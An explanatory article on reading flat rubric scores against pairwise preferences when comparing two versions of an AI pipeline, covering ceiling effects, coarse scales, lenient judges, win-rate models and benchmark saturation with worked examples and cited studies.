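# Ceiling effects and small samples: how to read a flat rubric score when comparing two versions of an AI system

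## When judges prefer the new version but the rubric score hardly moves

A rubric evaluation grades an AI system's answers against a written list of criteria, each with its own score levels. Teams that build on language models use these evaluations to decide whether a change was worth making, such as swapping the model, rewriting a prompt, adding a search tool or inserting a step that checks the draft. They grade the old and new answers with the same rubric. This tests the whole pipeline, meaning the language model and its prompts, tools and processing steps, as one system.

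The two versions often get nearly identical average rubric scores, even though people or model judges who see both answers tend to pick the new one. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. A team that trusts only the score may discard a real improvement, but trusting only the preferences may lead it to ship a version whose answers are merely longer.

### From items to a delta

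In an evaluation, both versions answer the same set of prompts or tasks, called items. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads each answer separately and assigns a level on every criterion. The evaluator adds or averages those levels into one score per answer, then averages the scores over all items to get a mean for each version. The delta is the new version's mean minus the old version's. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes running several attempts at each item because a language model's output varies from run to run.

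*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report on model judges (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), calls this pointwise scoring and contrasts it with pairwise grading, in which the judge sees two answers to the same item and picks the better one. The share of comparisons that the new version wins is its win rate. A judge who would give both answers a five can still prefer one, so pairwise grading can pick up differences smaller than one rubric step. But a win rate doesn't show how good either version is, since a rate of 65% is possible whether both are excellent or both are poor.

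Pairwise judging also has its own source of error, the order of the answers. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had four model judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, in both orders. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used both methods on the same material. Fifteen language models read 988 case files with the conclusions removed and proposed hypotheses worth investigating. A model judge scored the submissions from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria. Separately, it used the same criteria to compare submissions in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. In the three scientific subject areas, 95 to 98% of the rubric assessments were 4.0 or higher, and in every area the models' mean scores were within one point of each other. In the paired comparisons, the models'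 win rates ranged from 9% to 71%. Zhong and colleagues also express this contrast as a compression of 430 to 725 times, which is hard to interpret because it divides points on a ranking scale by points on a rubric.

### Words for chance

A team usually cares about the prompts users will send next month, not the 40 or 100 prompts in its evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain, because a different draw of questions would have produced a different mean.

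The standard error is how far an estimate, such as a mean or a delta, typically lies from its true value because of that sampling error. It shrinks as the number of items grows, but halving it takes four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, usually about two standard errors on either side. If a team repeated its evaluation many times with fresh items and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that any single interval either contains the true value or does not, and that even the long-run rate of 95% holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

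A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true difference is zero and the rest of the statistical model is correct. It is not the probability that the new version is no better. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is .05 or less. Experts misinterpret p-values too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found that all groups misread p-values and confidence intervals.

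Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. With 80% power, the usual target, one evaluation in five would miss a real gain of that size. Power is lower for smaller gains, which is why advice about sample size can look contradictory. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to a system have large effects, and adds that mature systems may need larger and harder sets. Teams often test a polished pipeline, where the remaining gain is small, with a set they built for detecting large early gains.

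When two versions answer the same items, the paired difference is the new version's score minus the old version's score on an item. Some prompts are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and subtracting item by item removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. In one of Miller's worked examples, where the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the delta (its squared standard error) by a third without adding items.

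### Twenty teachers and three lesson planners

A study from education contains the whole puzzle, including its weak spots. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, asked whether language models write better classroom activities when several of them work together under guidance from learning science. They built three systems:

- The single-prompt system imitates a busy teacher. It sends the model the subject, grade, standard and learning objective with the phrase "Generate learning activity".
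- The role-based system passes the work along a line of five agents, each a model with its own instructions. They identify what students must learn, choose a learning process, choose a teaching principle, write the activity and check it.
- The discussion system gives three agents different teacher personas. Each drafts an activity, collects comments from the other two and revises, after which a further agent picks one of the three revised drafts.

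The discussion system was by far the most expensive. It used about 72,000 tokens (word fragments) per activity, against 3,400 for the single prompt.

The three systems each produced one activity for each of 10 learning objectives, five in mathematics and five in science, for a total of 30 activities. Wang and colleagues recruited 21 US secondary-school teachers and dropped one, who had written off-topic comments and finished unusually fast. The remaining 20 each rated all three systems on four criteria adapted from an established rubric for school courses. They scored alignment with the learning objectives, opportunities for active learning, and clarity about the teacher's feedback from 0 to 3, and clarity about how students should interact from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 11. A model judge scored the same activities on the same rubric.

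| System | Teachers' mean (of 11) | 95% confidence interval | Model judge's mean (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 10.05 | 9.42 to 10.68 | 10.6 |
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 8.92 to 10.18 | 10.2 |
| Role-based | 9.05 | 8.28 to 9.82 | 10.1 |

The discussion system scored half a point higher than the single prompt. An analysis of variance, which tests for any difference among several means, gave p = .083 on the total score. A Friedman test, which uses only how each teacher's scores rank the systems, gave p = .044, but no follow-up comparison between two systems was significant. Active learning was the only one of the four criteria on which the systems differed significantly (p = .014), and the clearest difference there was between the discussion system and the role-based one (p = .050). The study therefore found no significant score advantage over the single prompt, which is what a teacher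 would actually type.

The teachers also disagreed with each other. Across all criteria, their Fleiss' kappa was −0.016, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

The model judge was more consistent but no better at distinguishing the systems. It gave every activity full marks for alignment and active learning, and did the same for 90 more activities that Wang and colleagues had generated with three other models. Six of the 11 points were therefore the same for every system, including those for active learning, the only criterion on which the teachers' scores had shown a difference.

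In written comments, teachers called ideas from the discussion system "so creative" and liked its ready-made worksheets and real-world settings, such as a geometry lesson built around urban planning. They complained that handouts from the single prompt needed a lot of editing and that the role-based lessons could feel generic. But the comments were mixed, as teachers also praised the single prompt and complained that some of the discussion system's lessons tried to fit in too much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the teachers strongly preferred the discussion system, but the study never asked them to choose between two lessons. It therefore has no preference counts or win rate, only themes that the researchers drew from the comments.

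Wang and colleagues argue that the mismatch arises because standard rubric criteria fail to capture what experienced teachers value. They think agreement was low because good teaching depends partly on style and circumstance. They also acknowledge that a sceptical reviewer could take the non-significant total and the near-zero agreement as evidence that no meaningful difference exists.

The evidence does not fully support either reading. The rubric has no line for creativity or for a worksheet that is ready to print, so it could not reward those features directly. But if teachers' priorities differ so much that their scores agree no better than chance, we need to know how many of the 20 shared the enthusiasm, and the comments were not counted. The sceptic claims too much as well. Greenland and colleagues point out that in a small study even a large effect can be "drowned in noise", and p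 = .083 from 20 people is a poor basis for declaring three systems equal. The significance tests also treated the teachers as the sample, so they are much better evidence of what other teachers might think of these lessons than of how the systems would do with other learning objectives, and the study used only ten. Asking each teacher which of the lessons they would use would have shown how many preferred the new version.

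### Forty items, old and new

The lesson-planning study lacks the necessary numbers, so this example uses invented data. Suppose a team changes its pipeline and runs 40 items through both versions. A judge grades every answer from 1 to 5.

| Score | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 items | 29 items |
| 4 | 12 items | 9 items |
| 3 | 2 items | 2 items |
| Mean | 4.60 | 4.675 |

The mean rubric score rose by 0.075, a net gain of three points over 40 items. Seven scores rose by one point, four fell by one point and 29 stayed the same. If two of the seven had not risen, the mean would have gone up by only 0.025.

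The team then shows the judge both answers to each item and requires a choice between them. The new version wins 26 of 40, a win rate of 65%. The two versions' rubric scores differed on only 11 items, so at least 15 of the 26 wins came on items where the scores were tied. At least five explanations could account for this difference between the two methods.

- There may be no real gain. The new version is as good as the old one, and both the small positive delta and the 26 wins are luck of the draw. A fresh set of items would then tend to bring the delta back towards zero and the win rate towards one half.

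- The scale may have no room. The old version's mean is only 0.40 below the maximum, a distance known as headroom, and 26 of its answers already have the top score and cannot rise further. This is a ceiling effect. Anthropic warns that near the top of an evaluation "large capability improvements appear as small increases in scores".

- The rubric may have room but miss the gain, because the improvement lies in something that no criterion covers, as Wang and colleagues suspect of creativity and classroom usefulness. The items can miss it too. Anthropic tells of Qodo, a code-review company, which was at first unimpressed by the model Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks.

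- There may be too much noise for 40 items to show a gain of this size. Small deltas are common in published work. Anand collected 60 improvements that papers had reported on judge-scored benchmarks and found a median of 0.28 points on a 0–5 scale. On four sets of items, the smallest difference that Anand could separate from chance with a single judge was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. Those thresholds come from other items and judges, so they give a sense of scale and no verdict on a particular team's data. The invented delta would be about 0.09 on the same scale.

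- The preferences may come from something other than quality. Judges may favour the answer they read first, the longer one, or the one with tidier formatting. If the new version's answers differ in such a way, it can win 26 of 40 without being any more correct or useful. Here the flat rubric score would be the better guide.

Changing the judge can change whether a difference is statistically significant. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two automated research tools, one from Google and one from OpenAI, on the same 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's tool led by 0.073 on a score for coverage (p = .003). With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it led by 0.039 (p = .219). The confidence interval from the Gemini judge (−0.025 to 0.097) includes the Claude judge's estimate, so the two judges may well have measured the same small difference, even though only the Claude result met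 the conventional cut-off for significance.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A new version might be slightly better in a way that the rubric covers, on items too easy to show it, and also pick up a few extra wins because its answers are longer. All five explanations have to fit the same 40 pairs of scores and 26 wins, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which are correct.

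## Checking whether the scale had room to show a gain

A ceiling is worth checking for before running any significance test. It is the easiest explanation to check, because the team needs only the scores it already has. If the old version gets top marks on most items, the measured gain would probably have been small whatever the team had changed.

### Why the same gain looks smaller near the top

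Suppose that an answer's quality can take any value, and that a judge scores the answer according to the band its quality falls in. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, use a model of this kind for human ratings of machine-written text. Their latent quality follows a normal distribution, and boundaries called cut-points divide it into as many bands as the scale has levels. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) similarly treats the average rating from a panel of model judges, from 1 to 10, as a stepped version of a model's underlying tendency to behave in a certain way.

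For a worked example, let quality have a standard deviation of 1 and put the cut-points at −3, −2, −1 and 0. An answer below −3 scores 1, an answer between −3 and −2 scores 2, and so on up to 5 for anything above 0. The score is therefore 1 plus the number of cut-points that the answer's quality exceeds. If the average quality is μ, the chance of exceeding a cut-point c is Φ(μ − c), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Adding the four chances to 1 gives the mean score:

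mean score = 1 + Φ(μ + 3) + Φ(μ + 2) + Φ(μ + 1) + Φ(μ)

If two pipelines each improve by half a standard deviation of quality, the weak one goes from μ = −1.5 to −1.0 and the strong one from 1.0 to 1.5.

| Average quality (μ) | Mean score | Answers scoring 5 | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 3.00 | 7% | 1.01 |
| −1.0 | 3.48 | 16% | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 4.82 | 84% | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 4.93 | 93% | 0.29 |

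The weak pipeline's mean rises by 0.48 and the strong one's by only 0.11, although both improved equally. A score changes only when an answer crosses a cut-point. Most answers in the middle of the scale have another cut-point close above them, but most answers near the top have already passed the last one, so further improvement leaves their score at 5.

The last column of the table can also mislead a team. Scores near the top vary less, so the error bars around the delta are narrower, which can make the test look more sensitive than it is. If we assume 40 items and, for simplicity, independent scores for the two versions, the standard error of the delta is 0.22 for the weak pipeline and 0.08 for the strong one. But the delta shrinks by a larger factor than the standard error, so it is 2.1 standard errors from zero for the weak pipeline and only 1.3 for the strong one. The evaluation of the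 strong pipeline therefore estimates the mean score more precisely but is worse at detecting a change in quality.

Statistics that divide by the spread of scores can break down when the spread is tiny. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which examines the effects of replacing one model judge with another, reports this problem with a judge that gave nearly everything the same score. One of the paper's warning flags divides by the standard deviation within groups, which had become very small and unstable. Alone, the flag worked only with at least 40 rated objects, but 32 were enough when the audit also checked whether the most common score made up more than half of all scores. In the running example, fives make up 65% of the old version's scores and 72.5% of the new version's, so both would trigger that check.

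Raters also tend to agree less when scores are near the top of the scale. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians ranked AI-written medical notes. As the notes improved, the clinicians' agreement on tau, a measure of how closely two rankings match, fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43. The study attributes the drop to most notes now scoring similarly well, not to the clinicians being less consistent. Similar scores may also have contributed to the near-zero agreement among the 20 teachers in the lesson-planning study, where mean totals were all above 9 out of 11.

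### The counts to make, in order

The first thing to check is the share of answers at the maximum score. In the running example it is 26 of 40, so only 14 items can raise the delta, though the other 26 can still lower it.

The next step is to calculate the headroom, which here is 0.40. The delta could not have been larger than this, even if every new answer had scored 5. The team should compare the headroom with the smallest gain it would care about. If it had decided beforehand that only a gain of at least half a point would justify the cost of the new version, these items could not have shown one.

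The team should then repeat both counts for each criterion, because an average can hide which criteria have room to improve. A mean of 4.60 over four criteria could come from 4.60 on each, or from 5.0 on three and 3.4 on the fourth. In the second case, the fourth criterion has plenty of room, but a gain there raises the average by only a quarter as much, and the other three can only lower the delta. The lesson-planning study is close to this case. The model judge gave the single-prompt system full marks on two of the four criteria, so the system's entire headroom of 0.8 points lay in the other two.

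The last check is the number of items on which both versions score the maximum. The totals given so far don't determine this number, so we will assume that all seven rises in the running example went from 4 to 5 and all four falls from 5 to 4. Both versions then score 5 on 22 of the 40 items, or 55%. These items count as ties even if one answer is much better than the other. Of the other seven ties, five are at 4 and two are at 3, so the ceiling cannot explain them.

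The worked model gives a rough estimate of how much the ceiling may have shrunk the delta. With its cut-points, a mean of 4.60 corresponds to an average quality of about 0.46, and 4.675 to about 0.62, so the new version's apparent gain is 0.16 standard deviations of quality. In the middle of the scale, the same gain would have raised the mean by about 0.15, twice the observed delta. This is an illustration, not a correction to apply, because the cut-points are invented and real ones need not be evenly spaced (ordinal regression estimates them from the ratings). Still, it shows that a crowded scale can halve a delta even when the underlying gain is not large. If a team finds 65% of its answers at the maximum, a gain could be bigger than it looks, but the crowding is not evidence that there is one.

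### How many top scores are too many

Researchers who develop health questionnaires commonly say that a ceiling effect is present when more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. This threshold is a convention. It makes most sense for questionnaires used to track individual patients, since a patient who starts with the highest score cannot show improvement.

A limit of 15% is strict for the mean of a set of answers. In the worked model, when 16% of answers score 5, a small gain in quality moves the mean 97% as much as it does in the middle of the scale. That figure falls gradually, to 73% when 50% of answers score 5, about half when 70% do, and 31% when 84% do. How much of this loss a team can accept depends on the size of the gain it is looking for.

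Telling the best answers apart becomes difficult much sooner. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated increasingly able groups of people taking the same test. Among the top fifth, the correlation between true and estimated rank was 0.545 with 0.2% perfect scores, 0.375 with 7.4%, and 0.276 with 24.7%. Most of the drop came before the 15% mark. A different statistical model with a bounded scale did no better, because people who answer every question correctly have identical data and no model can separate them. For the same reason, a team cannot find out which of two fives is the better answer by analyzing the scores differently. It would need new information, such as a direct comparison.

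*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which studies language models that tidy up code recovered from compiled software, required a "ceiling rate" below 0.60 and an "informative-pair rate" of at least 0.20. The old version in the running example would fail the first limit, with a ceiling rate of 0.65. If an informative pair is one in which the two scores differ, the example would pass the second, with 11 pairs out of 40 (0.275). A team could reasonably copy these limits if it fixes them before seeing the scores, but they are judgement calls from one study and have no firmer basis than the 15% convention.

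A high share of scores at the maximum also doesn't prove that the ceiling has hidden an effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which reports experiments on whether personalised AI scenarios make policy risks feel closer, checked for this by refitting its results with a Tobit model, a type of regression that counts a top score as "at least this much". In its first study, scores clustered at the top on only one attitude question, where 27.4% of the comparison group and 27.6% of the treated group chose the maximum. The estimated effect was 0.02 with or without the correction, so there was no sign of a hidden gain. In the second study, the treatment raised the share at the maximum by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

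So a team should also check whether the share of items at the maximum score changed. In the running example it rose by 7.5 percentage points, so some of the improvement may lie above the top score. A Tobit model can estimate that improvement, but only by assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. Because only three items account for the rise, the estimate would mostly reflect that assumption.

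Looking only at the items where the old version had room to improve tends to exaggerate the gain. Some of those items are ones where the old version scored low partly by chance, and a second attempt by the same version would tend to score higher on them too. In the running example, 14 old answers scored below 5. Seven of them rose and none fell, an average gain of 0.50, which could be mistaken for a substantial improvement that the other 26 items have diluted. Selecting by the new score gives the opposite result, because on the 11 items where the new answer scored below 5, the new version was worse than the old by an average of 0.36. A fairer split would sort the items by something that neither set of scores can influence, such as the marks of an earlier version of the pipeline.

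*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores sway model judges, used a regression for the same purpose. It had found that ratings shifted downwards, which could be a ceiling effect because a rating near 5 has little room to move any other way. The downward shifts were larger near the top of the scale (slope 0.211, 95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.408), although random error in the baseline ratings would by itself push the slope in that direction. But ratings away from the ceiling also fell, by 0.227 on average, so the study concluded that closeness to the ceiling was not a sufficient explanation.

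### Ceiling, coarse scale, lenient judge or solved task

Scores can bunch together for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. In a true ceiling effect, the answers differ in ways the rubric is meant to capture and the judge could recognise, but the top level is so broad that they all qualify for it.

A coarse scale can hide a gain even when almost no answers get the top score. If the worked model keeps its cut-points but the answers are all of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around −0.5 (the middle of the band for a score of 4), nearly every answer scores 4. If quality then rises by 0.2, a fifth of the band's width, the mean goes from 4.00 to 4.07, a third of the rise that a scale without steps would have shown. The headroom is a full point, so a team that checked only headroom would think its scale was fine. The warning sign is a large number of identical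 scores below the maximum. One measure in *A Memorization Floor* had a similar profile. Its ceiling rate was 0.028, far under the limit, but it failed on its informative-pair rate, which was only 0.092 because the measure could not separate most pairs.

A lenient judge doesn't use the lower levels of a scale, even when the scale has enough levels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when model judges rate single answers without a reference answer, their scores cluster near the top and often tie. A team can test its own judge by giving it answers of known quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did this with answers that a benchmark had marked as correct or incorrect. When its judges had no reference answer, they gave the correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and the incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When they were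 shown the reference answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30. The answers and the scale were the same both times, so the gap was smaller the first time because the judges had no reference answer to check against.

Comparing the judge's ranking with a person's is a weaker test. In *A Memorization Floor*, a model judge and a human rater both preferred the tidied code in at least 18 of 20 pairs, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the gap in the model judge's ratings was 2.8 times as large as the gap in the human's. There was only one human rater, so it is unclear whose gap was closer to the truth. Agreement about order is weak evidence that a judge uses the whole scale, and the delta depends on how the judge uses it.

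The remaining possibility is that the pipeline has already solved the task. To check, the team can mix deliberately flawed answers in with the real ones. If the judge marks the flawed answers down and still gives fives to nearly everything from the pipeline, then the pipeline meets the rubric's criteria on these items, and a flat score is the right result. The team may still want harder items or new criteria, but those would test something different.

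*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) distinguishes an "instrumental" ceiling, which a better rubric can remove, from a "structural" one, in which the models behave too much alike for any rubric to separate them. Regrading the same material with a sharper rubric can help show which kind is present, because the gap between models should widen if the ceiling is instrumental. In the paper's role-play evaluation, the gap widened with the same two models, judge and scenarios, so the study classed that ceiling as instrumental. A gap can also widen because a new criterion rewards something irrelevant, such as length. That is less likely here because all five new criteria favoured the stronger model, though this depends on a judgement about which model is stronger.

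### Comparing deltas across models

Teams often try the same change on several models to see which benefits most. If the models start at different distances from the maximum score, comparing their score changes can lead teams to the wrong conclusion.

In the worked model, both pipelines improved by the same amount, but the weak pipeline's delta was 0.48 and the strong one's was 0.11. A report might wrongly conclude from these deltas that the change helps weak models four times as much as strong ones. The gap between the deltas, called a difference-in-differences, is 0.37, while the true difference between the gains is zero. Deltas can even rank the gains in the wrong order. If the strong pipeline had improved by a full standard deviation, twice as much as the weak one, its mean would have risen from 4.82 to 4.98, and its delta of 0.16 would still be only a third of the weak pipeline's.

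A common remedy is to divide each delta by the headroom, which is the distance from the original score to the maximum. The weak pipeline closed 24% of that distance and the strong one closed 60%, so the strong pipeline appears to have gained two and a half times as much. The true gains were equal, so the raw deltas understate the strong pipeline's gain relative to the weak one's, and dividing by headroom overstates it. Dividing by headroom is a legitimate way to measure how much of the remaining shortfall disappeared, but it doesn't recover the gain in quality.

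*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) dealt with the problem by repeating its central comparison on three scales: percentage points, log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and the share of remaining errors removed. Accuracy had risen from 17% to 62% on the easy tier of a benchmark and from 57% to 66% on real data. The easy tier gained more on all three scales, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The size of the shortfall depended more on the scale. An estimated 78.5% of the benchmark gain failed to carry over to real data when measured in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in errors removed. If a team runs the same check and the direction changes with the scale, as it does in the worked model, the team should not claim that one model benefited more.

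Looking at the levels separately also shows where on the scale a delta comes from. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) uses the share of responses at or above each level. A five-level scale has four such shares that can change, and merging the levels into two groups shows only one of them. The four changes add up to the delta. In the running example, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 65% to 72.5%, while the share scoring at least 4 stayed at 95% and the shares for lower levels didn't change. The whole delta of 0.075 therefore comes from the boundary between 4 and 5. A model with the same delta from turning 2s into 3s would have improved in a different way.

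The same distortion occurs at the bottom of a scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment in their users, with 0 as the best score. Its tests subtract each model's score in control conversations from its score in conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. One judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.289, while the other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207. The second judge's higher scores raised the baseline most for the models that had behaved best, the Claude family, so their measured effects shrank or changed sign. Across 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the first judge's scores produced one negative effect and the second's produced eight. The two judges still ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. *CoMPASS* therefore treats its ranking as reliable but the effect sizes as specific to its main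 judge.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Public benchmarks also run out of room to show gains, which researchers call saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". The definition requires that the best models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still get measurably different scores on it.

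Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of test questions, then:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

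The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. With n itself, the standard error for MATH-500 falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which would put the benchmark in the low class. In their own sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes when they switched from √n to n, although the rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.92. The ranking of the benchmarks is therefore much more reliable than the count of saturated ones.

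The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 while its top models scored around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. A team whose scores bunch at 79% still has room on its scale and should first look for the cause in its number of items or in the models themselves.

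They then looked for properties that went with a high index:

- Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The saturated share rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties.
- Larger test sets went with less saturation, the other consistent result. Part of this follows from the formula, since a larger n lowers the standard error and with it the index.
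- Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.
- English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which may explain the difference.
- Open-ended and multiple-choice formats showed no meaningful difference, and neither did questions built from templates compared with questions written freely.
- Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference either. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

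For a team with its own evaluation set, the set's age is probably the most relevant of these factors. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target gradually reduces the differences between scores, though their data cannot establish the cause. Something similar can happen when a company tunes its pipeline against the same 40 prompts for a year. The team cannot simply put its rubric means into Akhtar and colleagues' formula, because the formula applies to accuracy-like metrics and scores from a judge need their own estimate of noise.

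## Finding out what the pairwise preferences add

When judges grade each answer separately, too many answers can get the top score, and the steps between scores can be too coarse to show a difference. Choosing between two answers side by side avoids both problems. In the running example, the new version's wins on items with tied rubric scores may therefore reflect quality that the scores missed, but judges also choose answers for reasons that have little to do with quality.

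### What a choice can register

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) evaluated the same 7,000 pairs of answers with separate scores and with direct comparisons. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while the direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the study's reference labels favoured one answer, and the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

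A finer scale reduces ties between answers, but pairwise comparison reduces them much more. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three model judges assess 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges put between 75% and almost 100% of their scores on multiples of five, so the scale was equivalent to one with only about 7 to 12 equally used levels. Two or more answers tied for the top score on 60–66% of prompts with a five-level scale, 40–47% with the 0–100 scale, and 4–10% when the judge compared every pair of answers.

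A pairwise choice also lets the judge weigh qualities that the rubric leaves out. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing model judges, people compared answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The English annotators called ties on 46.5% to 96.0% of pairs for the four specific criteria, but on only 13.8% for overall quality. Something outside those criteria may have decided many of the pairs, though a slight lead on one criterion could also have done so. The pattern varied by language, and the French annotators called ties on 4.9% of pairs for both relevance and overall quality.

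### From a gain in quality to a win rate

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model that connects choices to a hidden scale. That scale can be the same normally distributed latent quality as in the worked model for rubric scores, but Thurstone's model needs no cut-points because the judge picks the answer with the higher quality.

Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1 for both versions and that the new version's average is higher by d. If the qualities of the two answers are independent, the difference between a new answer and an old one has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The new answer wins whenever that difference is above zero, so

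win rate = Φ(d / √2)

For a gain of half a standard deviation, this is Φ(0.5/√2) = Φ(0.354), or about 64%. The old version's average quality does not appear in the formula, so the win rate is the same wherever on the scale the gain occurs. The rubric deltas from the worked model are very different:

| Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Rubric delta from a mean of 3.00 | Rubric delta from a mean of 4.82 | Win rate |
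|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 76% |

A win rate also has a ceiling, at 100%. A version that is two standard deviations better than another wins 92% of comparisons, and a third standard deviation adds only six percentage points. Successive versions of one pipeline rarely differ by that much.

The formula also assumes that the qualities of the two answers to an item are independent and that the judge perceives them perfectly. In practice, a hard prompt tends to lower the quality of both answers. If their qualities have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference falls to 2(1 − ρ), and at ρ = 0.5 the half-deviation gain produces a win rate of 69%. Judge errors lower the win rate. If the two answers are independent and the judge's perception of each has its own random error with a standard deviation of 1, the variance doubles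 to 4 and the win rate drops to 60%. The same improvement can therefore produce different win rates depending on the items and the judge.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Each version has a strength θ, and the probability that the new version (n) beats the old one (o) is

P(new beats old) = exp(θₙ) / [exp(θₙ) + exp(θₒ)]

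With only two versions, the Bradley-Terry model expresses the win rate in other units. The 26 wins and 14 losses in the running example give a difference in strength of ln(26/14) = 0.62. The model becomes useful with three or more versions, because it combines all the comparisons into one ranking. If version B beats A 64% of the time and C beats B 64% of the time, it predicts that C will beat A about 76% of the time. Thurstone's model gives almost the same figure. Both models place the versions on a single line, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

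Thurstone's formula lets us compare the two results in the running example. A win rate of 65% corresponds to a gain of 0.54 standard deviations, while the rubric means suggest a gain of 0.16. With a gain of 0.16, we would expect about 22 wins in 40 comparisons. The new version won 26, but chance typically moves such a count by about three wins. The scores and the preferences could therefore both reflect one modest gain, although the preferences might also reflect something the scores don't capture.

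### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

To find out which method recognises quality better, researchers need answers whose ranking they know in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) created such answers for 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting counter-arguments to a brief and finding contract provisions that a change of control would trigger.

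For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels called intermediate, good and excellent. The prompt set six qualities to the chosen level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers for each task at each level, so different lawyers rarely saw the same text.

The 51 practising lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

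| Measure | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer, per judgment | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks with "excellent" ranked above "intermediate", after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

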